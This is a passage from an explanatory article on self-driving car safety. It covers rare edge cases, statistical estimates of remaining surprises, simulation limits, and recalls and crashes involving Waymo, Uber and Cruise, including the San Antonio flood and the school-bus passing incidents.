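| Each kind arises once in | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Miles between surprises before testing | 1 million | 1 million |
| Average encounters with each kind during the test | 10 | 0.01 |
| Kinds that never appear in the test | Probably none | About 99,000 |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | Probably no surprises left | 1.01 million |

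With 100,000 kinds of surprise, the engineers would fix about 1,000 problems and reduce the rate of surprises by 1 per cent. Halving the rate would take 69 billion miles of driving, or more than 300 years for a fleet that covers 4 million miles a week. This assumes that every fix works the first time and breaks nothing else.

Statisticians say a distribution like this has a heavy tail, meaning that each rare event is very unlikely but there are so many that together they matter. There are reasons to suspect that driving has such a distribution, although Koopman did not show that it does, and one of the slides puts a question mark after the term. Koopman pointed out in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026) that familiar things can combine in surprising ways. A car that recognizes people, poles and stop signs must still distinguish a pedestrian leaning on a fixed stop sign from a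 construction worker holding a movable one. The car should stop and then go at the fixed sign, but at the worker's sign it must wait until the worker turns the sign round. Twenty features that may each be present or absent give more than a million combinations.

That count overstates the problem, because many combinations call for the same response. A car that brakes for a sofa in the road will probably brake for a mattress too. The number of situations the car gets wrong matters more, but outsiders have no good estimate of it.

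If rare situations follow a heavy-tailed distribution, a company will see more incidents as its fleet grows, even if its cars get no worse. In a mailing-list post, *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash*, the safety engineer Matthew Squair (2018) summarised Koopman's point that very rare events become visible once companies greatly increase the number of vehicles. Koopman gives the same explanation for the run of robotaxi incidents in 2026. Growth by itself does not raise the risk per mile, though, so a rising count of incidents is weak evidence that the cars have become more dangerous.

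### Estimating how many surprises remain

*Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020), a post on Koopman's blog, proposes that companies measure how often they encounter new surprises before deciding whether to deploy, since they cannot count the surprises they have not yet encountered. A surprise here is a gap in the requirements or something about the world that the developers did not know. An ordinary software bug does not count, because the developers knew what the software should do but implemented it incorrectly.

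The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives a simple way to calculate the rate. Count the kinds of surprise that have appeared exactly once, call that number f, and divide by the miles driven:

rate of new surprises ≈ f / n

If one kind of surprise has a rate of r per mile, the chance that it appears exactly once in n miles is rn × e^(−rn). Dividing by n gives r × e^(−rn), which is the rate of that kind multiplied by the chance that it has not appeared at all. Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected total rate of the kinds still unseen, which is why the formula works.

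After 100 million miles without any fixes, each of Koopman's two imaginary cars would have encountered about 100 surprises. With 100 kinds of surprise in all, many would be repeats. About 37 kinds would have appeared exactly once, so the estimated rate of new surprises would be 0.37 per million miles. With 100,000 kinds, almost none would be repeats, and the estimate would be about 1 per million miles.

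Fixing a problem can keep its repeats out of the record. If engineers update a car's software to handle fallen trees, the car will drive round the next one and nobody will log a surprise. Each kind of surprise then appears only once in the record, and the estimate comes out too high. The company therefore has to record later encounters with the same situation, including those the car handled well.

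Software engineers have for decades used another set of tools, called reliability growth models, to decide when a program is ready to ship. They plot how many new faults each round of testing finds, fit a curve and extend it. Suppose a test fleet finds 40 new kinds of surprise in its first 10 million miles, 20 in the next 10 million and 10 in the next. If the number keeps halving, only about ten more remain.

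The rate of surprises may not keep halving as testing continues. If half of a car's surprises came from 50 fairly common kinds and the other half from 50,000 very rare ones, a rate that started at 1 per million miles would fall to 0.57 after 200 million miles of testing and fixing. After a billion miles it would still be 0.50, because almost all the rare kinds would remain, so extrapolating from the early decline would underestimate the later rate. Koopman calls this limit the *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, and argues that a cycle of driving, failing and fixing may never make a car acceptably safe.

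Both methods also fail when the future differs from the past. A low rate measured in Phoenix in May is a poor forecast for Atlanta during a storm, and a major software update can make old data misleading. Both methods also require people to look for surprises, including those that did no harm. A count of surprises doesn't measure severity, because a car that mishandles a traffic cone and a car that drives into floodwater each count as one.

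A long test period without surprises is less reassuring for a large fleet than for a single car. Koopman's post suggests that testers who have seen no surprise in hundreds of thousands of hours can reasonably expect not to see one every hour after deployment. That is true of a single car, but by the rule of three, 100,000 hours without a surprise are consistent with a rate as high as one every 33,000 hours. A fleet of 3,800 cars that each drive ten hours a day covers 38,000 hours daily, so it could still have about one surprise a day.

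### The flooded-road recall

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio, Texas, where the speed limit was 40 miles per hour. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The flood swept the car into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026), but nobody was hurt.

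The same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive if there was a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. Four days later, its safety board decided to recall all 3,791 of its driving systems capable of driverless operation. The final remedy was still under development on 11 May, according to a letter from the regulator, NHTSA (*ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026).

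On 20 May a storm flooded streets in Atlanta and several more Waymo cars got stuck. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (AJC, 2026) reported that a car carrying one of its videographers stopped in water three times. First it tried to pull over for safety in a flooded church car park, and a Waymo employee had to reverse it out remotely. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Finally, under a bridge, it took the lane with the deeper water while cars in the other lane were getting through. Waymo said the flooding began before the weather service issued a flash flood advisory, one of the signals Waymo uses to monitor conditions.

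The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods* reported that Waymo then paused service in five cities. The company separately suspended freeway rides because of problems in construction zones. In November the cars had trouble with water again, this time in San Francisco. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) notes that the company had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance. Even so, one car blocked a flooded junction and another was disabled elsewhere in the city. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reported that the stranded cars caused traffic jams.

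Roads too flooded to cross are rare per mile driven, but they can still be foreseen. The Next Web objects to calling floods edge cases at all, since heavy rain is routine in Atlanta and San Antonio. Koopman uses the term for anything under-represented in a system's training data, however common it is on the road. By that definition, a flood can be an edge case for a self-driving car even in places where it is ordinary weather.

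The San Antonio car detected the water on the road, so somebody must have anticipated it, and it was not an unlisted hazard in the broad sense. Either the engineers judged that slowing down would be enough, which would make it a discounted hazard, or they intended the car to stop and the safeguard failed. The recall report gives no cause, so the public record does not establish which explanation is correct. The Next Web attributes the accident to the lack of a rule that would stop the car for water, but the regulator's documents do not confirm this.

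An analyst could have found the problem before a flood by using STPA, a method that examines when each command would be unsafe. Asked when "continue at reduced speed" is dangerous, an analyst could readily answer that it is dangerous when the water is deep enough to carry the car away. Deciding what the car should do about it is harder, because the depth of a flood is difficult to judge from its surface, and a car that stopped for every puddle on a 40 mph road would risk a collision from behind. More examples of flooded roads might have helped the engineers set the threshold, so their rarity was a real handicap there, but it is a much weaker excuse for having no safe response to deep water.

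Some hazards discovered only after deployment involve common situations. An earlier recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), concerned stopped school buses, which are on the road every school day.

### Simulation and its limits

Engineers can use a simulator to create dangerous situations that are too rare on the road. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, explain why this rarity matters for training as well as testing. A neural network learns by averaging the adjustments calculated from its examples. Suppose one example in a million is safety-critical and the rest contribute only noise. Under simplifying assumptions, Liu and Feng show that the variance of the average is then at least a million times what it would be if engineers could leave out the ordinary examples. They add that a good training set needs near misses, in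 which the car did something right, as well as crashes.

One remedy is importance sampling, in which engineers make a rare event more common in the simulator and then correct the results for the difference. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van on one trip in 100,000. Engineers simulate 10,000 trips and include the pedestrian on half of them, which is 50,000 times the natural frequency. If the car hits the pedestrian on 200 trips, they divide the simulated crash rate of 2 per cent by 50,000 to get an estimated rate of one crash in 2.5 million trips. Without importance sampling, they would have to simulate about 2.5 million trips to expect one crash.

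In practice, the savings have been smaller. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-Event Simulation* (O'Kelly et al., 2018) tested a complete driving system on a simulated highway and estimated its accident risk 2 to 20 times faster than ordinary random sampling. Liu and Feng warn that the errors of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and note that most tests using it had covered only simple scenarios. Another approach is to search deliberately for situations where the system fails. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2018) argued for this kind of adversarial testing because random tests can miss failures entirely.

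Simulators have improved a great deal since then. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) presented one that can generate camera and lidar data for events its cars have almost no chance of recording, such as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes, so it does not rely only on what the fleet has recorded. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports tens of billions of miles of simulated driving. It also explains that replaying recordings is not enough, because the other cars in a replay carry on as before whatever the driverless car does. In Waymo's "closed-loop" simulation, the other cars react when it swerves or brakes.

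Koopman replied in 2018 that simulation "only tests things you have thought of". This is true of the features a simulator models, but not of their combinations. A simulator that varies 20 features at random will produce combinations nobody has considered, and the car may fail in some of them. But if the simulator treats water as a shiny surface with no depth, no number of runs will show the car floating. Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure. If the test checks only for collisions, a car that slows down and rolls into a flood may pass.

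Engineers cannot apply the rule of three directly to simulated miles either. Ten billion simulated miles without a failure would put a very low upper bound on the failure rate only within the simulator. To apply that bound to a real city, engineers must know that the simulator behaves realistically and how often each situation arises in that city. Koopman expects generated data to help with some unusual combinations but doubts that it will be sufficient.

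According to The Decoder, Waymo's new simulator could generate a flooded residential area when it launched, two months before the San Antonio accident. The accident does not show that simulation failed, because Waymo has not said whether it had tested floods on faster roads or, if it had, what the cars did. But the ability to generate a flood does not mean that Waymo had checked whether its cars would stop for one.

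Simulation is probably most useful after a real incident has shown engineers what to simulate. They could turn the one flood in San Antonio into thousands of simulated floods, varying the depth, current, light and speed limit. They should also vary the cause, because Waymo's interim restrictions relied on weather monitoring and map changes, and a burst water main can flood a street on a clear day. Waymo did not answer when the Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked how a car would respond to a burst main.

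## Objects and situations the software cannot represent

The Waymo car in San Antonio detected the flood before driving into it, so the mistake was in the software's response. In similar accidents, the car sensed an object but treated it as something else because its software had no category for the object or no accurate model of how it moves.

### From sensing to planning

Driving software has traditionally worked in stages. Cameras, radar and lidar measure the surroundings. The software groups the measurements into objects and labels each one, for example as "vehicle" or "pedestrian" (classification). It links successive sightings of the same object to work out its speed and direction (tracking), estimates where the object will go next (prediction), and chooses a path and speed that avoid a collision (planning).

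Each stage of the software passes a simplified description to the next. Suppose an early stage labels a mobility scooter as a parked motorcycle. The lidar may have measured the scooter's position to within a few centimetres, but the prediction stage treats parked motorcycles as stationary, so the planner may work correctly and still cause a crash by steering through the space the scooter is about to enter. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an early error can spread in this way by changing the inputs and decisions of later stages.

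### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving division killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a modified Volvo SUV with a human operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

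The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and it used the label to predict the object's goal. For example, it normally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", so it predicted that the object would stay where it was and ignored it unless it was directly in the SUV's path. It also assigned no set goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that they would cross, but only from their measured movement and only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

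It never recognised this one. The recorded data show what it did instead:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
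| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane and directly in its path |

The changing labels did so much damage because Uber's tracking software stopped using an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed, and treated the object as new. Calculating speed requires at least two positions, so after each change the software had no speed for the object and usually predicted that it would not move. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers nearly 8 metres in 5.6 seconds, roughly the width of two traffic lanes. The sensors recorded this movement, but the software kept discarding the earlier positions that would have revealed it.

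The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, then did not brake or warn the operator for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay was meant to give the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. When it ended, the software calculated that the braking it was allowed to use could not prevent a crash. It was not designed to brake hard merely to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The SUV was travelling at 39 miles per hour just before it hit the pedestrian.

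Removing the delay alone would probably not have prevented the crash, because most of the time available to avoid it had passed while the software was changing labels. Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking immediately within that limit would have reduced the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 miles per hour, or to a little over 20 with the faster build-up that Uber later allowed.

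The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to act. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as one of the contributing factors.

Uber knew of the general hazard that people cross roads away from crosswalks. It trained its operators for this with motorised dummies, and operators told investigators that they met such pedestrians in service. Uber relied on the operator as the main safeguard, and that safeguard failed. It had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritising conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its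 system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally.

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the Tempe crash and resumed in December 2018, at no more than 25 miles per hour and with two operators in each vehicle. By then, its software kept an object's earlier positions when it relabeled the object, and it counted crossing outside a crosswalk as one of a pedestrian's possible goals. Uber had also removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and found a way to keep Volvo's braking system on. In the company's own simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This is good evidence that Uber had fixed this particular sequence, but the engineers already knew what the pedestrian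 would do when they changed the software.

### An articulated bus and a towed pickup

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car in San Francisco hit the back of an articulated city bus at about 10 miles per hour, according to The Robot Report. The car, which belonged to General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise, had recognised the bus but misjudged its movement.

According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car first detected both halves of the bus as the bus pulled out from a stop. When the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear half hid the front. The bus then slowed down, but the software calculated that the hidden front half was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it, so the car began to brake too late. This differs slightly from Koopman and Widen's account, in which the software ignored the rear half. In Cruise's account, the software predicted the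 rear half's movement from a front half it could no longer detect.

Cruise's software relied on an estimate of how the bus's hidden front half was moving, even though the visible rear half was slowing down. The assumption that the back of a bus follows the front is normally correct, and it is sensible for software to keep track of things that have gone out of view, since a child who walks behind a parked van is still there. But Cruise's software used old information for too long. Uber's had the opposite problem of discarding it too readily, so a fixed rule about how much history to keep would not solve both problems. The software has to compare its stored estimates with current measurements.

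Cruise had introduced the flaw in a software release ten weeks before the crash. It updated all 300 affected driving systems two days after the crash and reported no other collisions from the same cause.

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The truck was driving along the shared center turn lane, with part of the pickup sticking out into the lane to its right. A Waymo car came up behind in that lane and hit the pickup. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

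Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the problem to an incorrect prediction of how the towed vehicle would move. The pickup's rearmost wheels were turned, which kept it at an angle to the truck. Waymo did not disclose the incorrect prediction. The software may have predicted that the pickup would swing into line behind the truck, as a trailer would, or that it would travel in the direction it was pointing. The pickup did neither, though either prediction would be right for most vehicles.

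Waymo called the situation exceptionally rare, and the two collisions are consistent with that because both involved the same tow truck. But two collisions within minutes suggest that a Waymo car was quite likely to make the mistake once it met the truck. If one human driver misjudges an odd load, the next may well judge it correctly, whereas both Waymo cars ran software with the same flaw. Waymo developed an update and installed it across the affected fleet of 444 vehicles by 12 January 2024.

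### Poles, gates and chains

Software can also misjudge an object that does not move. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car in Phoenix was pulling over at low speed in an alley when it drove into a wooden utility pole. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision required four conditions at once:

- the pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the surface the car could drive on
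- the perception system gave the pole a low "damage score"
- the pole was in the car's intended path
- there was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided

Waymo did not define the damage score, but it presumably estimates how harmful it would be to hit an object. A car needs some such estimate to drive over leaves or through a drifting plastic bag without braking. In this case the software treated a solid pole as though hitting it would do little damage, but the collision dented the car.

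Koopman argued in *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024), while acknowledging that this was speculation, that the software had correctly identified the pole but that somebody had set the whole category of utility poles as acceptable to hit. That setting would explain the crash, and it would apply to every utility pole in every city. Waymo reported only the low score, which could also have come from a misjudgement of that one pole.

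The map's accuracy is also open to dispute. Koopman considered the map correct, since the alley was drivable apart from the poles. But Waymo described its map update as bringing the area around poles up to its own specifications, which implies that parts of the map had fallen short. Waymo changed both the map and the software in all 672 affected vehicles so that avoiding a pole would no longer depend on either alone.

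Gates, chains and similar barriers caused far more collisions. Waymo cars hit them 16 times between December 2022 and December 2024, again without injuring anyone. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to how the software detected the barriers or responded to them, without giving more detail. The software might fail to detect a chain because it is thin and has open space above and below it. A map may also show a driveway as open road when somebody has since closed the gate. In either case the car would act as if the way ahead were clear.

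When the US regulator began investigating in May 2024, Waymo had already identified these barriers as an area for improvement and was working on updates. The later collisions therefore involved a hazard the company knew about. The public record does not show how serious Waymo had considered it, or whether existing protections had failed.

### Why nothing appears in the failure table

An FMEA table of component failures would have had no obvious line for the Tempe crash, because the lidar, radar and brakes all worked. The table could include "loses an object's history" as a failure mode of the tracking software, but an analyst looking for departures from the design would have had no reason to add it, because the software was designed to discard that history. The one-second delay was also part of the design, so the analyst would have had no reason to list it either. ISO 26262 has a similar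 gap, since it covers only hazards caused by malfunction.

A fault tree could represent the utility pole case by joining its four conditions with AND. But an analyst would first have to think of those conditions, and three of them are ordinary facts about an alley, a map and a route.

Hazard analysis can catch these omissions before deployment. An engineer reviewing how Uber's tracking software was meant to work, as well as how it might fail, could have asked what would happen if an object's label changed twice in a second. The rule that discarded an object's history when its label changed was part of the design, so a reviewer could have read it and objected. ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, calls for this kind of search. A company that used only a component-based method would have found the problem only by chance.

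A neural network is harder to examine in this way, because nobody writes down the rules by which it recognises a pedestrian. Engineers train it on labelled images, adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. They can write a requirement such as "detect every pedestrian within 80 metres", but they cannot define a pedestrian in terms of pixels and check the network against that definition. The training images take the place of a definition. If few of them show people pushing bicycles, reviewers have no document that records the gap.

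Qi and colleagues make a related point about STPA. In all the papers they surveyed, analysts treated the whole network as a single component. That works for conventional parts with well-understood specifications, but a network's error may originate in one of its internal layers. They therefore propose an extension, DeepSTPA, which adds these layers to the analysis, along with the development process that most of the papers left out. This gives analysts more places to look for a cause, but it does not supply the missing definition of a pedestrian, and the added possible causes are useful only if some of them turn out to be real.

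Some companies are moving from separate stages to "end-to-end" networks, which learn to drive more directly from sensor data. Jeremy Carlson, who leads research on autonomous driving at S&P Global Mobility, told Tech Brew in 2026 that this helps vehicles reason through situations they have never encountered. A system with no fixed list of labels cannot fail because a label is missing, but engineers may find its errors harder to trace. The NTSB could explain the Tempe crash in detail because the software had recorded a label and a predicted path at each moment.

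### Detecting the unfamiliar

A different remedy is to have the software detect inputs unlike those in its training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection.

The need arises from how an ordinary classifier calculates its confidence. The network gives each category a score z and usually converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

probability of category i = e^(z_i) / (sum of e^(z_j) over all categories j)

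Suppose the categories are vehicle, bicycle and pedestrian, and an object scores 6, 2 and 1. The probability of "vehicle" is then about 98 per cent. Scores of −4, −8 and −9 would give the same probability, because only the differences between scores affect the result. A sofa lying in the road could therefore be classified as a "vehicle" with 98 per cent confidence, even if none of the categories fits it well.

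Detectors use other signs that something is unfamiliar. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) presents one trained on artificial examples, made by pasting objects from other photographs into street scenes. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an add-on that needs no further training. It picks out suspicious areas on the road and checks them with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review of the field, describes lidar as promising because it records detailed shapes and copes well with changes in lighting.

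*DriveOSS* (2026), by researchers in Ingolstadt and Los Angeles, contains 52 real driving scenes recorded in clear, cloudy, rainy and snowy weather and at night. The test scenes include kinds of object that do not appear in the training scenes. The researchers found that current 3D perception systems still have major difficulty with such objects.

People who build the vehicles can sound more confident. Ed Olson, chief executive of the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility, told Tech Brew that general vision software does "a pretty good job" with oddities such as a pedestrian carrying a disco ball, and he considers unusual human behaviour the harder problem. Software could handle most strange objects, as he suggests, and still fail too often for a large fleet. In the same article, Russell Ong of the data-labelling company iMerit said carmakers want nearly 99.997 per cent reliability, or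 about three errors in 100,000.

A detector can also score well while missing an entire object, because a common measure counts pixels rather than objects. This measure is the false positive rate at 95 per cent detection. Researchers adjust the detector until it flags 95 per cent of the pixels that belong to unfamiliar objects, then measure what share of the ordinary pixels it flags by mistake. If the only unfamiliar objects in a set of test images are a cow that takes up 9,600 pixels and a chain across the road that takes up 400, a detector that finds the whole cow and none of the chain has found 96 per cent of the unfamiliar pixels. That is enough to meet the 95 per cent threshold, even though the car will still hit the chain.

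False alarms limit how sensitive a detector can be. If it checks ten images a second and one in 1,000 triggers a false alarm, it will raise a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. A car that braked each time would be a hazard to the traffic behind it. Engineers can require the alarm to persist over several images, but this leaves less time to respond, as Uber's one-second delay did.

Even an excellent detector might have missed the problem in the crashes described here. Such a detector compares an object's appearance with what the network has learned. The pickup was moving unusually, travelling backwards, but it still looked like a pickup. The articulated bus probably looked ordinary as well. In Tempe, the person and the bicycle both belonged to known categories, so a detector might not have flagged either. If Koopman is right about the utility pole, it was labelled correctly but given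 the wrong damage score. A detector can also miss an object that the network confidently misclassifies. When an unfamiliar object shares enough features with a known category, the network's internal response looks normal, and the detector does not flag it.

Engineers could add a check that compares each prediction of an object's movement with what the object does next. If the software predicts that a bus will keep a steady speed and the bus slows at 2 metres per second squared, the prediction will be wrong by 1 metre after one second and by 4 metres after two. When the error grows, the software would stop relying on its motion model and leave more room, whatever the object's label. Repeated changes of label could also serve as a warning, and in Tempe they began more than five seconds before impact. Neither check would help with a pole that the software correctly predicts will stay still,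 and both would produce false alarms.

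## Software updates that create conflicts between rules

Changing how a car predicts the behaviour of other road users can create a hazard, because other parts of the software act on those predictions. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for school buses and then drove past them while children were getting on or off. Waymo traced some of these events to a software update that had created a conflict between two reasonable rules.

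### Two rules and one prediction

When an American school bus picks up or drops off children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, a stop sign hinged to its side. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals and stay stopped. Waymo's software had features to keep its cars from impeding "priority vehicles", which included public buses and school buses. These features are useful because a driverless car that stops in a narrow street can trap a bus.

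The recall report that Waymo filed with NHTSA in December 2025 explains how the two rules came into conflict:

1. A car met a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out, and stopped or began to stop.
2. The software predicted what the bus and other nearby vehicles intended to do.
3. From these predictions, it determined that the car might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle.
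4. It gave priority to getting out of the way, and the car drove on before the bus had turned off its lights or pulled in its stop arm.

The features for priority vehicles had existed for some time without causing this behaviour. According to Waymo, it appeared only with the software release of 20 August 2025, which changed the method for predicting the intentions of other road users. Waymo did not disclose what the new method predicted about the buses. It may have predicted that a bus waiting at the kerb was about to pull out. If so, the prediction was reasonable, since a bus does pull out soon after children board, and the car could have driven on without any part failing.

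### From the August release to the recall

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo issues the release with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release broadly |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 miles per hour for a school bus, then drives on with the stop arm still out; this is the first known case |
| 25 September | Waymo receives the first of 12 citations (traffic tickets) that it later links to the conflict |
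| October | Engineers find the cause and write a software change |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides to send out the change without waiting for the next regular release |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected vehicles in stages |
| 14 November | Waymo receives the last of the 12 citations |
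| 2 December | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files recall 25E084, which covers 3,067 driving systems |

Waymo was still installing the fix on 14 November, so the car that received the last citation may not have had it yet. None of the events was a collision, so a crash register would not have recorded the problem.

Waymo found the first case through its own monitoring, but the regulator, NHTSA, learned of the problem from the news. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an event in Atlanta, also on 22 September. A Waymo car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus and halted. It then drove round the front of the bus and down its left side, passing close to students getting off. Waymo's report gives no city for its first case, so it is unclear whether the two accounts concern the same bus. NHTSA reasoned that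 similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week.

About four weeks passed between the release and its broad deployment. A gradual rollout like this gives engineers a chance to catch problems early, but only fairly common ones. The fleet received the 12 citations over about seven weeks and some 14 million miles, or roughly one every 1.2 million miles. If a tenth of the fleet had the new software during the four weeks, those cars would have driven about 800,000 miles, with about a 50 per cent chance of receiving no citation. Waymo's chance of catching the problem was somewhat better than this suggests, because its monitoring could also detect events that led to no citation.

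Koopman argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if the behaviour was new that autumn, Waymo had driven its earlier miles with different software, and its record on those miles did not predict how the cars would behave around school buses. The dates support this, since Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025, before the August release. The record is still good evidence about behaviour that the update did not change, but nobody could be sure in advance which behaviour that was.

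### Incidents the update may not explain

The conflict over priority vehicles was probably not the only reason Waymo's cars passed school buses. Waymo's engineers found the conflict while investigating "increased rates" of these passes, which implies that some had happened before the increase.

The number of citations also suggests that the conflict may not explain every incident. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA's defects office to Waymo, refers to 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented by 24 November. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the conflict, so at least seven of the Austin incidents were not among them, though some of the seven may have had the same cause without leading to a citation.

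The cars' behavior also varied. AJC (2025) obtained video of six incidents in Atlanta. At least three times, a car crossed a double yellow line to get around a bus. In the other incidents, the car slowed or stopped briefly and then continued.

In one Austin incident, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to a school district letter cited by The Robot Report. In the letter, the district also counted five incidents after Waymo had assured the district that new software would solve the problem. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Austin officials knew of at least three incidents after 17 November, when every affected car had the fix.

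The district asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when students travel to and from school. Waymo declined, saying it believed its recent software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Koopman points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in its cars or used bus-tracking apps to keep the cars away from school buses. These measures would have reduced the risk whatever was causing the incidents, whereas a software fix removes only the causes that engineers have found. Waymo would have had to spend money or reduce service, but only for a few hours on school days.

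### The wrong answer on 12 January

Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reported that by January 2026 the Austin school district had counted about two dozen incidents and the NTSB had opened its own investigation. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a 12 January event in which the car drove on for a different reason.

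Just before eight in the morning, a school bus stopped on an undivided road in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, a service whose staff give the cars information or advice from a distance. After another car passed the bus, an agent in Michigan replied "No", and the Waymo car drove past with the stop arms still out. The car behind it did the same, and there was no crash.

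This event can be explained without the conflict between the two rules. The car had stopped, its software sent a query about the signals, and the car moved off after a person gave the wrong answer. The November fix could therefore have worked as designed without preventing the event.

The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. The agent may have answered "no" because of a poor view of the bus, or may have been misled by the four cars that had just driven past it. The wording of the question could also have contributed, because "no" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off.

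The other five vehicles that passed the bus were ordinary passenger cars, so the Waymo car did no worse than they did. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told Claims Journal that the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's cars broke school-bus laws perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. Settling the disagreement would require dividing each group's violations by the number of stopped buses it met, which citation counts don't include.

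### The recall query of November 2026

Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reported another incident on 25 March 2026.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation and opened a recall query (RQ26006), an inquiry into whether an earlier recall had corrected the defect. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo completed the fix. It will assess whether the fix was adequate and look for the causes of the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The total number of incidents is confidential, according to the regulator's filing, cited in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

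Most of the incidents could have come after the fix without the cars getting worse, because the period after the fix was much longer. Suppose the cars illegally passed 20 buses in the nine weeks between the broad deployment of the August release and the end of the fix, and 21 more in the next 16 weeks. Most incidents would then have come after the fix, although the weekly rate had fallen by about 40 per cent. The fleet was also growing, so the rate per mile would have fallen further.

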